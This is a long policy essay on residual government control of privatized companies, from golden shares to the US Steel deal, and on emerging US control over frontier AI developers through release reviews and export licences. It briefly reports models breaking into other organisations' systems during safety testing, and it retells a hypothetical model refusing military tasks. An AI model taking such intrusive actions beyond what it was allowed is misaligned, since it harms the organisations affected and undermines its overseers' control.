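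It is unclear whether the seizures are slowing. The law firm NSP counted 980 billion rubles of seized assets in the first eight months of 2026, about half as much as a year earlier, according to figures the newspaper Kommersant published in September. NSP also found fewer challenges to old privatizations and more anti-corruption suits. In July, The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026) relayed a report that the official who had led the campaign had lost his job. But seizures made up 40% of the value of Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, up from just over 20% in 2025, according to NV's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. If both sets of figures were right, the value of all deals would have fallen by about three quarters, so the two sources probably count seizures differently.

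The Russian state is supposed to auction the assets it takes to the highest bidder, but Arnold Khachaturov, a researcher whom NV cites, says that more than 90% of them go to state corporations or old friends of President Putin. A sale to a friend of the president returns a firm to private ownership, but it is a poor example of state control ending, because the new owner has seen what happened to the last one and will be reluctant to make a decision the Kremlin dislikes.

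## How much control do governments keep after they sell?

Russian owners have to guess what the Kremlin will tolerate, but governments in rich democracies usually put the powers they keep in writing, so researchers can count them. These powers are a form of residual control, the influence a government keeps over a firm after selling most or all of it. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) found that at the end of 2000, governments still had large stakes or special powers in 62.4% of the privatized companies in its sample.

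### Counting what governments kept

Bortolotti and Faccio began with 205 companies whose shares OECD governments had sold on stock markets before 1997, and could trace the owners of 141.

To measure a government's votes, they followed each chain of owners back to the state and treated the chain as only as strong as its weakest link. If a state owns 80% of a bank and the bank owns 37% of an airline, the state controls 37% of the airline's votes. Lufthansa shows how much this matters. At the end of 1996 the only direct government stake was 1.77%, which belonged to the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. But a state development bank held 37.45%, the railway and the postal bank held 1.43% between them, and a holding company with a Bavarian public bank among its main owners held 10.05%:

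1.77 + 37.45 + 1.43 + 10.05 = 50.70%

The last item is doubtful, because the method also credits the same 10.05% to the insurer Allianz and to an association of savings banks. Without that 10.05%, the state would still have had about 41% of the votes, far more than anyone else.

Bortolotti and Faccio looked for special powers in the prospectuses that companies publish when they sell shares. They obtained 104 prospectuses and found such powers in 65. They assumed that no such powers existed at the 37 companies for which they had no prospectus.

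The reported percentages imply that in 2000 governments were the largest shareholder in 42 of the 141 companies, with 52% of the votes on average. In another 46 they had only special powers. The two groups total 88 companies, or 62.4% of the 141, down from 65.2% in 1996.

A government with 52% of the votes can choose the board, but one with only special powers may have no more than a veto over one kind of decision. The count of companies with special powers includes those whose charters only require the headquarters to stay in the country. That count is the same in both years, so the study may have missed some powers that lapsed. The study is good evidence that governments seldom gave up all control, but not that they still ran two thirds of the companies.

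### Did control lower the companies' value?

If politicians use firms to provide jobs and favours, investors should pay less for firms that politicians can still influence. Bortolotti and Faccio tested this in their 2006 working paper by comparing each company with a private one of similar size, usually in the same country and industry. They measured value as the price of a company's shares divided by the book value of its equity.

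In 1996 the privatized companies were worth less than their private counterparts. The gap was 0.55 for companies in which the state was still the largest shareholder and 1.50 for the rest. By 2000 neither gap was statistically significant. After allowing for debt, size and other differences, companies with larger state stakes generally had higher values, and special powers had no clear effect on value.

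Bortolotti and Faccio suggest that investors expected the state to rescue the companies it controlled. Seven of the 49 state-controlled companies (about 14%) received a bailout during the period, compared with six of the 92 others (6.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the explanation is right, state control may still have been harmful, because taxpayers bore a cost that share prices did not reflect. The published article omits the tests of value.

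### What each instrument can do

A golden share can give a government very little power or a great deal. The usual British version carried no vote at shareholders' meetings, but nobody could hold more than 15% of the company without the government's consent. At the French defence company Thomson-CSF, the government's representative could veto any board decision.

A voting cap limits how many votes one shareholder can cast. If the cap is 20%, an investor who buys 45% of a company has no more votes than a state that owns 20%.

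In a pyramid, the state controls one company through another, as at Japan Post's bank. With more levels, its share of the income can become very small. Suppose it owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of an energy group, which owns 51% of a power company. The state can choose the board at every level, but its share of the power company's profit is only

0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 13%

A concession is a contract to run an asset, such as an airport or a toll road, for a fixed period, after which the asset returns to the state. Unlike most of the other instruments, it can require a company to act, for instance to widen a road before a certain date.

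| Instrument | What the government can block | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | The acts listed in the charter or law | Anything the owners don't propose |
| Voting cap | A takeover by one large shareholder | Other shareholders to vote its way |
| Pyramid with a majority at each level | Almost anything | Acts that break the directors' duties to other shareholders |
| Board seat | Nothing, unless the seat carries a veto | A decision that most directors oppose |
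| Approval of foreign buyers | A change of owner | The present owners to invest, or a better buyer to appear |
| Concession terms | Breaches of the agreed prices, service or upkeep | Anything the contract leaves out, unless it pays for the change |

Most of these powers only let a government block decisions, but it can trade its consent for something it wants. If closing one plant would save a company $20 million a year, the company would spend up to that much at another plant to get a minister's consent. A company has to ask for consent more often when the veto covers more of its decisions.

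### The European cases

The European Commission thought golden shares kept out investors from other member states, and it took many governments to court. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against Portugal, which had limited foreign holdings in privatized companies, and against France, which could block large purchases of shares in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The judges accepted that France had a good reason to protect its oil supplies. But the French rules did not say when the minister would block a purchase, so investors could not predict a refusal and had little basis for challenging one.

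Belgium won its case on the same day. Its energy minister could oppose the transfer of gas pipelines, and certain management decisions, if they endangered the country's gas supply. The companies did not need prior approval. The minister had to act within strict time limits and give reasons, and a court could review the decision.

Spain and Britain lost their cases the next year, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003). The judges saw no need for Spain to hold a veto over a tobacco company or a commercial bank, because neither existed to provide a public service. They accepted that Spain's powers over oil, electricity and telephone companies had a legitimate purpose, but ruled that the powers gave officials too much discretion, even with a ten-year limit. They also rejected Britain's argument that its special share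 in the airport operator BAA was a matter of private company law.

According to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*, the ruling against the BAA share threatened golden shares in 24 other British companies. BAA's share price rose by less than 2%, so investors either expected the ruling or thought the golden share had cost them little. Three years later, a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA. Britain kept special shares in defence companies, including QinetiQ, because the EU treaties make an exception for arms production.

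Germany's dispute over Volkswagen lasted longest. A 1960 law capped each shareholder's votes at 20% and let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they held shares. It also raised the majority needed for important resolutions from the 75% in ordinary company law to 80%, so Lower Saxony could block them with its 20% stake. The European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007) reports that Germany defended these rules as protection for workers and small shareholders but could not explain why they were necessary.

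Germany then dropped the cap and the guaranteed seats but kept the 80% rule. The Commission asked for heavy fines but lost in 2013, because the judges said they had objected to the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony therefore still has its veto. *Germany will uphold the veto over Volkswagen's strategic decisions* (Ciechanowicz, 2013) credits the law with helping to stop a hostile takeover by Porsche.

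According to Antonaki's *Privatisations and golden shares* (2019), Belgium was the only country in more than twenty years of such cases to persuade the court that its special powers were justified. Antonaki thinks the court was too strict and left governments too little room to take part in the economy.

### From special shares to screening

European governments increasingly adopted laws that let them review foreign purchases across whole industries. In 2012 Italy replaced its special powers over particular privatized companies with a "golden power" over any company with strategic assets in fields such as defence, energy and communications. In 2019 the EU adopted common rules for screening foreign investment. Britain passed a law in 2021 that lets ministers block or undo purchases on national security grounds, even when the buyer is British.

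Screening usually gives a government a say only when somebody wants to buy a firm or its assets, whereas a golden share can give it a say in a plant closure at any time.

Governments can still use takeover screening to influence a company's major business decisions. In 2025 the Italian government let the bank UniCredit bid for a rival, Banco BPM, only on conditions that included leaving Russia, and UniCredit withdrew the bid. But European judges have set limits on screening. In 2023 they ruled that Hungary could not stop an EU company from buying a gravel quarry merely because the buyer had owners outside the EU.

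### The US Steel share

The United States government obtained a golden share in US Steel, a company it had never owned, by threatening to block a foreign purchase. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel of Japan from buying the company. Donald Trump had also opposed the purchase, but he approved it that June after the companies promised to invest $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government the golden share. A former Justice Department official told S&P Global that it was not normal for the government to receive shares in a company it was reviewing.

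The share pays nothing and cannot be sold, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath. It lets the president appoint one director and veto certain decisions. PublicSource lists these:

- reducing the promised investment
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- closing or idling plants
- moving production or jobs abroad
- buying competing businesses.

US Steel's charter gives the vetoes to Trump by name. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates (The Deep Dive, *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*). After his presidency, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. A White House official said that later presidents could also take it over, although the charter does not mention them (reported by Newsio, 2025).

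Trump at first kept the vetoes over U.S. Steel for himself. In November 2025 he gave them to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, as the government's director. Under *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), each man keeps his role until he leaves government or the president decides otherwise.

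Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years. The Daily Upside reported that Trump's officials refused, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the powers would last forever.

The best-documented use of the share is the threat that kept the Illinois plant running in 2025. US Steel had planned to stop processing steel there but keep paying the workers, so it could argue that it was not closing the plant. It dropped the plan after the threat, and in practice the power to prevent a closure also kept the plant processing steel.

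In 2026 the golden share complicated a pay dispute at US Steel. The company and the United Steelworkers union had until 30 September to agree on a new contract, and health care costs were a major obstacle, according to Raw Story's *‘What a phony!’ Trump said to be ensnared in steelworker trap* (2026). Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) also described complications for Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival that was negotiating with the same union.

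The vetoes listed above don't let the government order US Steel to pay more for health care, but managers who need permission to close a plant cannot easily threaten the union with closures. A president who has already saved one plant will also find it hard to tell steelworkers that he has no say in their contract. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share had put Trump in a difficult position.

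### A safeguard, or power without ownership?

Keeping some control can make a sale possible. If voters will accept the sale of a port only when the government can block a hostile buyer, then without a veto the state would keep running the port. Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel is a clear case, since two presidents had opposed it and one changed his mind after the company offered more investment and the golden share. Laws that let governments block foreign buyers of firms they never owned have also spread, so these vetoes are probably not just a habit left over from state ownership.

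The other reading is that governments sell the right to a firm's income but keep control of the firm. This fits pyramids best, because the state can keep choosing the managers while others put up most of the money. It also fits vetoes without a stated purpose, such as the French power over Elf. Belgium's narrow power over gas pipelines looks much more like a safeguard. The golden share in US Steel partly fits both readings. A government might need a steel plant in a war, but it is hard to see how the company's name or a headquarters in Pittsburgh affects national security.

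A golden share can easily outlast its purpose. Governments under budget strain have often sold ordinary shares to raise money, but giving up a golden share raises nothing, so a treasury has no reason to press for it. Golden shares are more likely to end when they have an expiry date or when an outside authority can strike them down. Britain's special shares in its regional electricity companies expired in 1995, and takeover bids soon followed. The US government's golden share in US Steel has no expiry date, and the United States has no equivalent of the European Commission to challenge it.

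## What would make state control of frontier AI developers last?

The US government can delay the release of an AI model without owning shares in its developer. It did so twice in June 2026, once by order and once by request. Most of this control is only months old, so it is too early to say that any of it is hard to reverse. But the kinds of groups, skills, secrets and expectations that have kept other enterprises under state control are beginning to develop around AI.

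### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified government work. In early 2026 the Defense Department asked to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, MeriTalk reported.

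By April the department had ended its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products on department projects, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Contractors could still use Claude in their other work.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the results so far conflict. In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled in late August that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk under a second statute, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails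 for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). That case was still open when Judge Lin ruled (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In early September the Pentagon was still treating Anthropic as a risk (OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026)).

In June the president made the Pentagon's position a rule for all suppliers. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies must make sure that no company can switch off an AI system they depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The government has this power as a customer, so the power does not apply to a developer that sells nothing to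 these agencies.

### How officials came to decide on releases

An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, uses classified tests of the models' hacking skills to decide which ones qualify. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create one, and the order cites none.

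Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law instead, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both from all users. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that officials believed people could get around Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. The models returned on 1 July.

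Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was legal. The regulation the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the department applied it to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because users get answers from the model but never receive the model itself. The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on those answers.

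On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later. In August, the leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework for future reviews, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

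### Powers, habits and proposals

| Arrangement | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | A power in use, which Anthropic is contesting in court |
| Export licence for access to a model | A power used against one developer, on doubtful legal grounds |
| Contract terms under the June memorandum | A power over companies that sell to defence and intelligence agencies |
| Government review before release | A habit, which the developers have agreed to continue |
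| Limited release at officials' request | The start of a habit |
| Public stakes in developers | A proposal |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the habits are voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what the government did to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. The release of GPT-5.6 supports this view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to open the model to everyone on its release day. The government got its way against the company's wishes, so its control passes the practical test.

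Public stakes are much less advanced. On 5 June Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, in talks the Irish Times described as early (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Altman reportedly proposed that all the leading developers each give a 5% stake to a US sovereign fund (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

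A 5% holding would bring income but few shareholder votes, much like the government's stake in Intel. Altman presents it as a way to share the gains from AI with the public, and people may defend a fund that pays them. If developers worth a combined $4 trillion gave up 5%, the fund would hold $200 billion. Paying out 2% of that each year would distribute $4 billion, or about $12 per American. Hardly anyone would campaign to keep $12 a year, but officials who could decide how to spend the $4 billion would have a good reason to keep the shares.

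### Control by degrees

The AI policy researchers Cheng and Katzke predicted in 2024 that the US government would take control of AI developers one measure at a time, which they called "soft nationalization". They expected officials to want more control as AI became more important to national security. But they thought a full takeover was unlikely, because some of the developers belong to companies worth over $1 trillion and a takeover could slow the research that made them valuable. The government could get most of what it wanted from less drastic measures, which range from reporting rules to inspectors on site and government-appointed directors. Cheng and Katzke did not recommend any of these measures.

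The events of 2026 fit the forecast well, since the government gained a say over releases without buying anything. But the theory that control follows security fears explains why control grows without explaining why it would outlast those fears. Control has already shrunk once. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the old one. This return to earlier methods fits Higgs's account, but the government also had a new reason to act, because Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking.

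The Cairo Review expects control to increase in three stages. The government first obtains information about models, then sets conditions on their release, and finally ties developers into classified work and decides who gets scarce chips and power. It would consider a formal takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. Four things could speed this up:

- a model with plainly dangerous abilities
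- a major advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on AI
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The Cairo Review predicts a "durable governance regime" in which developers stay private but operate like regulated infrastructure. It argues that disputes like the one over Fable reveal that nobody has clear authority over releases, and that officials then seek more power. This is plausible, but the stages have not come in order, since the government restricted two releases while federal reviews were still officially voluntary. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of methods than as a timetable.

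### Who would defend the controls?

The officials who test models are the most obvious defenders of state control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But the June order gave the main decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to the standards institute. The order also provided no dedicated funding.

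A security mission does not protect an agency from cuts either. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency recently lost about a third of its staff, some 1,000 people. The newest body is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. It is two months old and has had little time to gain outside supporters. For now these bodies look more like the Office of Price Administration, which had a large staff but few outside supporters, than like the national laboratories.

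Defence and intelligence agencies are a stronger constituency because they use the models. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was then trying to remove Anthropic's products, so someone in the department evidently thought Mythos was hard to do without. The nearest precedent is the nuclear arsenal's dependence on Los Alamos. But an agency can use a model under a contract with the developer, without a veto over the developer's other customers. It would have a reason to defend the veto if it wanted time to use a new model before adversaries could, though this is conjecture.

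The developers could also come to defend the reviews. Nolan reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that some people in the industry fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. If they are right, the leading developers would gain from the reviews and might defend them, as mortgage lenders came to defend the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. There is little sign of this yet. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that in June some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, which suggests they wanted predictable rules more than they wanted the reviews.

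### Classified systems and state computing sites

Once an agency has built its secret work around one company's model, replacing the model takes time and money, but the government has so far been willing to spend both. It began removing Claude from military systems within months, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. The June memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several companies, which should make each one easier to replace.

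The memorandum asks for a plan for secure state computing centres and a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money. It also directs the Energy Department to develop national-security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, its AI programme. If the government builds the centres and the range, they will probably resemble the national laboratories and could last for the same reason, which is that their computers and staff can easily take on new work.

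A state computing centre could last without the state keeping control of a private developer. The leading AI developers already sell to businesses and the public, so government work is unlikely to leave them without other customers. State sites could even reduce the government's need for control. If an agency can run a model on its own machines and the developer cannot switch it off, the agency depends less on the developer's goodwill, at least until it wants the next model.

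### Secret tests and an unpublished framework

There is more evidence of secrecy than of any other force that could make control last. The tests that decide which models the government reviews are classified, and the June memorandum called for a classified annex. The administration has not published the August framework. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. Developers may also be unsure, since one person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly decide what the framework covers.

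Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes checking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can find out what makes a model subject to review. It suggests officials could publish a rough threshold based on computing power or capability while keeping the dangerous details of their tests secret. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the government can tell whether a review still serves its purpose.

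The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which left almost nobody outside the weapons laboratories able to contradict their directors. AI is harder to keep secret because anyone with access to a released model can test it, whereas outsiders could not test a warhead. The precedent fits unreleased models better. In early 2026, the models that companies had trained but not released were about two months ahead of public ones, according to the America First Policy Institute. If the government restricted such a model, only its officials and the developer's staff could judge whether the restriction was still necessary.

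Secrecy has not prevented judicial review so far. One of the statutes used against Anthropic limits such review when the government restricts what it discloses about a decision, but Lawfare argued that the company had several ways around this limit, and the appeals court agreed to hear the case. The confidential export letter also appeared in the press within four days. The claim that secrecy will prolong state control is therefore still a conjecture.

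### Why developers ask first

The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models and regular consultation about major launches. A developer can have good commercial reasons to comply even if it thinks the government has no legal right to insist.

Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day. Waiting twelve days for approval, as OpenAI did, costs $120 million. If the developer launches without asking, the government might force it to withdraw the model for nineteen days, as happened to Anthropic. That would cost $190 million in sales and, let us say, another $500 million from customers who leave for good. The developer should wait if the chance of a forced withdrawal is above

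120 / 690 = 17%

The government therefore does not need to act often, as long as developers think it might. A threat was also enough at U.S. Steel, but there the government had a written veto, whereas AI developers consult the government based on a guess about what officials would do. If a court ruled that access to a model is not an export, developers might lower their estimate of the chance that the government would act from 20% to 5%, and a developer that cared only about money would stop consulting it.

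Consultation would be harder to end if customers began to rely on it. A bank might refuse to buy a model that the government had not reviewed, or an insurer might charge more to cover one. Developers would then lose sales if the reviews ended, much as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would pay more to borrow if they lost the government's guarantee. The only evidence of this so far is the fears that Nolan reports.

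### The case for lasting public authority

Many critics of the present system want the government to keep some power over releases, on a firmer legal footing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Fable the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the launch, but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order lays the basis for a workable mandatory system because it creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work where the public can see and question it. Frazier and Rozenshtein would use the Defense Production Act to survey developers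 every quarter, including about models they use only internally.

The main reason to make state authority permanent is that each new model can bring new dangers. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety testing. No event comparable to the end of a war will show that AI models have become safe. A government that had never reviewed a model would have good reason to start now, so reviews that continue for years will not by themselves be evidence of lock-in.

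The James Madison Institute warns that if a developer needs the government's approval to earn revenue, the government can demand other things in return. One administration could ask for proof of safety, and a later one could ask for changes to a model's answers about politics. Published criteria and appeals to the courts would limit this, but a law would also be harder to end than an informal practice, since Congress would have to repeal it.

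The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Each restriction would expire, but the power to impose them could remain law for decades, as the 1917 power over gold did. Congress could also give the power an expiry date but might keep renewing it, as it has with parts of the Defense Production Act.

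## What would loosen state control of frontier AI developers?

Governments have given up firms when they needed money, when the firms did badly, when foreign rivals exposed the firms' waste, and when a new party took office. These pressures mostly weaken state ownership, but the US government controls frontier AI developers through licences, contracts and threats, which cost it very little. They are therefore weaker in this case, and some could increase control.

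### The price of a stake

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above that price, Fortune reported, so Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion. At that value, a 5% stake would cost

0.05 × $2.2 trillion = $110 billion

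and a 51% stake would cost about $1.1 trillion. After the 2008 crisis, the government committed $307 billion to the five companies in which it took large holdings, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew another $191 billion. So 5% of Anthropic would cost more than twice as much as the rescue of GM, and 51% would cost more than twice as much as all seven rescues together, before adjusting for inflation.

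Anthropic's share price changes quickly. Investors briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*). A bid for half the company would push the price up further, and the buyer would take on contracts for computing power that Anthropic cannot cancel. The money from the public share sale covers only the first year of computing costs (Cirrone and Chu, 2026, *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*). Anthropic also has more than one class of share, so 51% of the shares might not carry 51% of the votes.

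Budget strain is therefore a good reason not to buy a developer, but little reason for the government to give up control it already has. If the leading developers each donated a 5% stake, as OpenAI's chief executive has reportedly suggested, the treasury would have no losses to stop, and it would have a reason to keep the shares if they were rising. (In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part in the idea.) The government could sell the shares in an emergency, but it spends about $7 trillion a year, so the $110 billion from a sale would last less than six days. Officials would have as much power over releases after the sale as before.

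A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). Economists had warned that a government in deficit would have to borrow to set up a wealth fund. That is a strong objection to buying shares, but it does not apply to shares that companies donate or have to surrender.

Control by licence costs the government even less, because it pays a few officials and testers while the developer and its customers bear the cost of any delay. Higgs's point about hidden costs implies that a government short of money should prefer licences to shares.

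A crash in AI shares could make it cheaper for the government to take stakes in developers. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) criticised the idea of public stakes on 1 November, when people were already debating bailouts. If a developer could not pay for the computing power it had ordered, the government might rescue it and take a large holding, as it did with GM. Such a stake could be easier to end than a donated one, because it is clearer when a rescue is over.

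### Would coercion ruin what the state wants to control?

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues that a government that forces its way into a developer will end up controlling one that has fallen behind. The essay's author, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier developer, sets out the argument as an invented continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

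In this story, the government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, then the newest one. The newest model refuses some military tasks, so the government compels Anthropic to retrain it. The work takes twice as long as usual, because employees stop staying late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors then worry that the government could requisition Anthropic's technology, and the company struggles to raise money for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees its debts in return for seats on the board and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, customers leave, and competitors overtake the company.

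State control of a frontier AI developer could loosen if its best researchers left or worked less. Officials can replace the chief executive, but they cannot make researchers work eighty hours a week. The company depends on these researchers because nobody has a reliable recipe for a better model and much of what they know is not written down. They can easily join a competitor, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many are rich enough to quit.

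Events since February 2026 have tested only the early part of the story. The government has punished Anthropic and forced it to withdraw two models for a time, but investors have not deserted the company. Its initial public offering in November raised more money than any before it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its research has not visibly slowed either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic has doubled in the past year. Fast progress can evidently continue under this kind of pressure, but forced retraining or a government-appointed board might do more damage.

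METR attributes much of the faster pace to AI speeding up the company's own work, which makes jhallard's argument less likely to hold in future. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. jhallard concedes that automation weakens the argument. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers may collapse under government pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks more like a defence contractor, which the government has long experience of managing. A government that waits might therefore gain control without losing the researchers it needs, because it would need fewer.

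Even if control slowed a developer down, officials might not notice. Suppose a controlled developer makes nine months' progress every year, while its competitors make twelve. It starts seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals, which is jhallard's estimate of the American lead in early 2026, and loses three months a year, so they catch up after 28 months. Each of its models is still better than the last, so an agency that used only those models would see steady improvement. Outsiders wouldn't see the models at all, because they would be classified.

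A comparison helped to end American airline regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were exempt from its rules and charged much less, so people could see how much the rules raised fares. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the board. Kahn decided that the board was too close to the airlines to be reformed and helped to get it abolished, as Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street recalls. Public AI models provide a similar comparison only if officials use them to judge the classified ones.

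The national laboratories have kept able scientists under state control for decades, partly because contractors employ them outside most federal limits on pay. But an AI researcher can move to another developer, whereas a weapons designer who left Los Alamos could not do the same work for a private competitor. The threat of resignations should therefore protect a developer that the government singles out. It does much less against a review that covers every leading developer, because researchers who moved from one to another would still be subject to it.

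Officials who notice a decline may respond with more control. They could direct chips and contracts to a cooperative developer that was behind, hoping it would catch up. jhallard expects a developer favoured in this way to lose the competitive pressure that drives progress.

### Two effects of Chinese competition

American restrictions on AI could drive customers to foreign rivals, just as waste at a state airline can drive passengers to other carriers. US officials cannot withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded. The Cairo Review predicts that the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model will lead more foreign governments and companies to adopt Chinese models, because access to them is more predictable. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures on customers who have switched, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American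 ones.

A review does more commercial harm to developers when that gap is small. If American models are seven months ahead, a 30-day review uses up a seventh of the time in which a developer has a better product to sell. If the lead shrinks to two months, the same review uses up half of it. Developers would then have a much stronger case for ending reviews.

But a smaller lead also gives security officials a stronger case for control. They would worry more about theft, foreign users copying a model's abilities, and whether the military was getting the best models first. The Trump administration has acted on both arguments. The president has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, while the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the officials in charge are responsible for exports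 or for security.

The government can also protect its developers by holding back their rivals. On 19 November it began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres. If chip controls work, American and foreign customers will have fewer good alternatives, so Washington can keep its reviews with less risk of driving them to rivals.

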